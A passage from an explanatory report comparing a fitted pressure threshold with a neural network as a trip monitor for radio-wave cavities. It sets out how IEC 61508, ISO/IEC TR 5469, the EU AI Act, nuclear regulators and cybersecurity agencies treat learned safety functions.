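Now suppose that a neural network with 30 inputs replaces the threshold and also catches all 50 test build-ups.

| Item | Threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pressure records at every power setting | Records of 30 measurements, in the combinations that occur in operation |
| Boundary | 50 of 50 caught, and a physical reason for the rule | 50 of 50 caught |
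| Code | Test of all 4,096 readings | Tests on a sample of inputs, proofs of limited properties, longest running time |
| Hardware | One gauge, electronics and switch | Same switch, 30 sensors, and tests of what happens when each sensor fails |
| Later changes | A new number that anyone can read | New weights and a new set of test build-ups |
| Weakest link | Pressure may rise too late | Readings may be unlike the records |

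Using a neural network instead of a simple interpretable model doesn't change the claim, the switch or the statistical evidence. Fifty catches in a row support a miss rate below 5.8% whether or not anyone can interpret the model. But the network's owner can no longer use the exhaustive test or the physical argument, and has to find something to replace them.

Retraining also creates a need for new test data. If engineers try ten versions of the network on the same 50 build-ups and keep the best one, its score is no longer independent evidence, because they used those build-ups to choose it. With 50 cavities, collecting 50 new build-ups takes about a year.

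The owner could avoid most of this work by keeping the threshold and using the network only to add trips, as CERN did when checking the LHC's quench heaters. The threshold's safety case then still holds, provided that the network cannot interfere with the threshold's hardware or software.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

IEC 61508 organizes this work as a life cycle. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how much to reduce each risk, write requirements for the protective function, design it, validate it and maintain it. After a modification, they return to the earliest step it affects. A higher SIL calls for more rigorous methods against software faults and a more independent assessor. The standard mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, but an owner can also use it to protect equipment such as these cavities.

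IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries, where engineers mostly configure ready-made safety controllers. The series (IEC, *Functional safety*, 2026) has its own rules for programs in restricted languages such as ladder diagrams and function blocks, and refers engineers to IEC 61508 for programs in general-purpose languages. A pressure threshold is an ordinary function block, but a neural network will usually need a general-purpose language, which brings in the heavier software requirements of IEC 61508 however the network was trained.

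The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and contains little about artificial intelligence. It advises against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 or above, but gives no method for assessing a boundary learned from data.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the German version of the draft that went to national committees for a vote, with public comments open until 28 January 2026. The IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware, for formal approval on 29 May 2026 and plans to close voting on 13 November.

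The draft sorts AI software into classes. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the new edition will apply on its own to Class I software, but will apply to Class II software only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III software, the text mentions only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it.

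The draft keeps a category of "low complexity" systems, for which some requirements can be unnecessary. In the 2010 edition, a system qualifies if its parts fail in well-defined ways and engineers can completely determine how it behaves under faults. A pressure switch wired through a relay to the source's power supply would probably qualify, but a microprocessor applying the same threshold probably would not.

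### Classes of technology and levels of use

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
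- **Class III:** no known set of methods achieves it.

The report combines the class with a level of use, which depends on how closely the AI is involved in the protective function. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the radio-wave source |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network trips the source |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the gauge for drift |
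| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A program chooses the limit for a trip |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not | A program chooses the limit for a warning light |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network adjusts the power so that build-ups are rarer |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A network sorts old records on another computer |

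At every level except D, the report's example scheme allows learning only during development, so it would rule out a monitor that kept adjusting its own threshold in service, however simple the monitor's rule.

Readability helps a model qualify for Class I but is not the criterion. The report assigns a model to Class I when engineers set its numbers by hand, as they often can for linear functions and simple logic. A model with learned numbers can also qualify if engineers analyse and verify the numbers afterwards, or extract general engineering knowledge from them and build on that. The CERN researchers did the latter when they turned a network's reliance on pressure into a threshold. But the report requires this knowledge to be validated, and their three hours of testing did not do that.

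The report classifies the parts of a neural network separately. The software libraries that do the arithmetic can be Class I, but the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III because its numbers are too complex to understand and verify. By the same reasoning, readable questions would hardly be enough to make a forest with 25,000 leaves Class I.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the report's descriptions into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists three uses that the first part covers: AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and a safety function without AI that keeps an AI system safe. A Simplex monitor with a conventional rule fits the last description. The series is still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April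 2026. If IEC 61508 is published first, developers of Class II monitors will have a standard that depends on an unfinished companion document.

### European Union law

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce outputs from inputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some simple prediction systems that achieve no more than a basic statistical rule would, but they treat learning from labelled examples as a typical AI technique. The guidelines give no automatic test, so the answers below are an interpretation of them, not settled law.

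| Monitor | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit that an engineer works out from physics | No |
| Pressure limit that a program fits to records | Unclear |
| Small decision tree trained on records | Probably |
| Neural network | Yes |

Two devices that both trip at 1.1 times normal pressure could have different legal status because an engineer set one limit and a program set the other. A device's size and readability don't determine its status.

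The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding draft, a system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU product laws or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a separate list, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this means critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Particle accelerators are not on the list, so the cavity monitor would probably not be high-risk. The same pressure rule might be high-risk if it monitored a city's water main, because the act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

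The high-risk duties include risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. People have to oversee a monitor that acts within 20 milliseconds by testing it beforehand, reviewing its trips and being able to take it out of service safely.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due. According to a European Parliament summary, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those on the infrastructure list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under sectoral safety law. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, also from 2 August 2028 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

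The Machinery Regulation, not the AI Act, is now the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI through secondary legislation.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A fixed threshold does not evolve, and on a plain reading neither does a network whose weights stay fixed after installation, although someone could argue that the network's behaviour evolved during training. The requirement would most clearly apply to a monitor that keeps learning in service, as the support vector machine for the LHC's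 quench heaters does. The regulation would not cover the radio-wave source, because it defines a machine as having at least one moving part.

### Nuclear, grid and cybersecurity bodies

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out joint principles from the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The principles are neither requirements nor official guidance. They rate AI systems by the significance of a failure and the degree of autonomy. A learned monitor that shuts down a reactor is high on both, since people cannot check its output in time. The regulators want such a system either to work properly or to have a more robust backup.

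They recommend technology that is "as simple as possible", so that engineers can analyse how it fails, and suggest that such technology could stop unknown AI failures from causing harm. One of their examples shows how AI can affect protection indirectly. A program that reduces maintenance on a plant's turbine could cause more turbine trips, then more reactor trips, and so more demands on the reactor's safety systems. In TR 5469's terms, that program belongs at level C, although it may look like level D.

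The regulators also write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Read literally, this would stop any learned monitor from supporting a SIL claim, since a SIL requires a failure probability. The statement seems too broad for a one-input threshold, which counts as AI under their definition if a program learned it. The 50 test build-ups give a bound on that threshold's miss rate. The objection is stronger against a network with many inputs, where it is much harder to know whether the tests resemble future demands.

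British regulators tried out AI proposals in a pilot, or "sandbox". According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, one recommendation was that developers should assume existing training data is no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase. Under that recommendation, the cavity owner would need new records before using the figure of 1.1 for a new cavity design, even though the monitor's rule is easy to read.

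Grid reliability bodies have mostly regulated how protection systems perform and how owners set them, whatever model the systems contain. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard PRC-004 gives owners 120 days after a protection system disconnects major equipment to determine whether the system acted wrongly. If it did, the owner has to look for the cause. An owner using a neural network could meet this requirement if they had archived the network's inputs and versions.

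Cybersecurity agencies have been the most direct about safety decisions. In December 2025, the American agency CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and partners in other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", partly because language models tend to invent plausible but false answers. A small fitted threshold does not have this problem. The agencies also describe factory controllers that already run small trained models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state.

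They advise owners to check whether an established method would do the job before choosing AI, and to define thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems when the AI performs badly. They also recommend that owners "explore interpretable models or tools that make AI decisions more understandable to humans" where possible, but call it "an open question" whether techniques for explaining opaque models are adequate for this equipment.

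The three groups define AI differently. The nuclear regulators class a protection system that acts at fixed limits as automation rather than AI, and the EU's recitals exclude rules written by people. The cybersecurity agencies concentrate on systems that learn, but they describe ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI without machine learning. An owner who writes "no AI" in a safety case should therefore state whose definition applies.

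### A duty to explain and a duty to demonstrate

A duty to explain requires the owner to give someone the reasons for the monitor's decisions, while a duty to demonstrate performance requires the owner to show that those decisions are right often enough. A monitor can allow the owner to meet one duty but not the other. For example, a pressure threshold that misses half of all build-ups is easy to explain, while a network that misses one in a hundred may be impossible to explain.

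IEC 61508 mainly requires a demonstration that the system is safe, although an assessor who cannot follow the design will find it hard to accept the demonstration. The AI Act requires both demonstration and explanation. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust, and transparent enough for the organization using them to interpret their output. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure.

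NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes how regulators, operators and developers examined a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in plant data. They considered explainable AI essential to the safety justification but insufficient by itself where the stakes are high. They also wanted well-governed, representative data and independent layers of protection.

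The main objection to requiring readable models is that it could exclude safer ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 states that high explainability sometimes goes with lower performance, and on the simulated power grid the best network detected more insecure conditions than a decision tree. If the cavity threshold had caught only 45 of the 50 test build-ups and the network 49, a regulator who insisted on the threshold would have left the owner with five cracked windows instead of one.

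Supporters of readable models can reply that the test shows nothing about demands of a kind it did not contain. Let u be the share of real demands that are unlike the tests. Suppose that on these the network misses half, while the threshold still misses one in ten because the physics has not changed. The network's overall miss rate is then

2% × (1 − u) + 50% × u

This equals the threshold's 10% when u, the share of demands that are unfamiliar, is one-sixth. The network is the safer monitor if u is lower, and a rule against it then does harm. If u is higher, the threshold is safer despite the network's better test score.

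An owner cannot determine u from the test results, but can collect evidence about it by running the network without authority to trip and counting how often the readings before real build-ups fall outside the training data. The threshold's 10% also needs evidence, because it depends on the assumption that gas will build up before an arc in conditions nobody has recorded, and an owner cannot confirm that by reading the rule.
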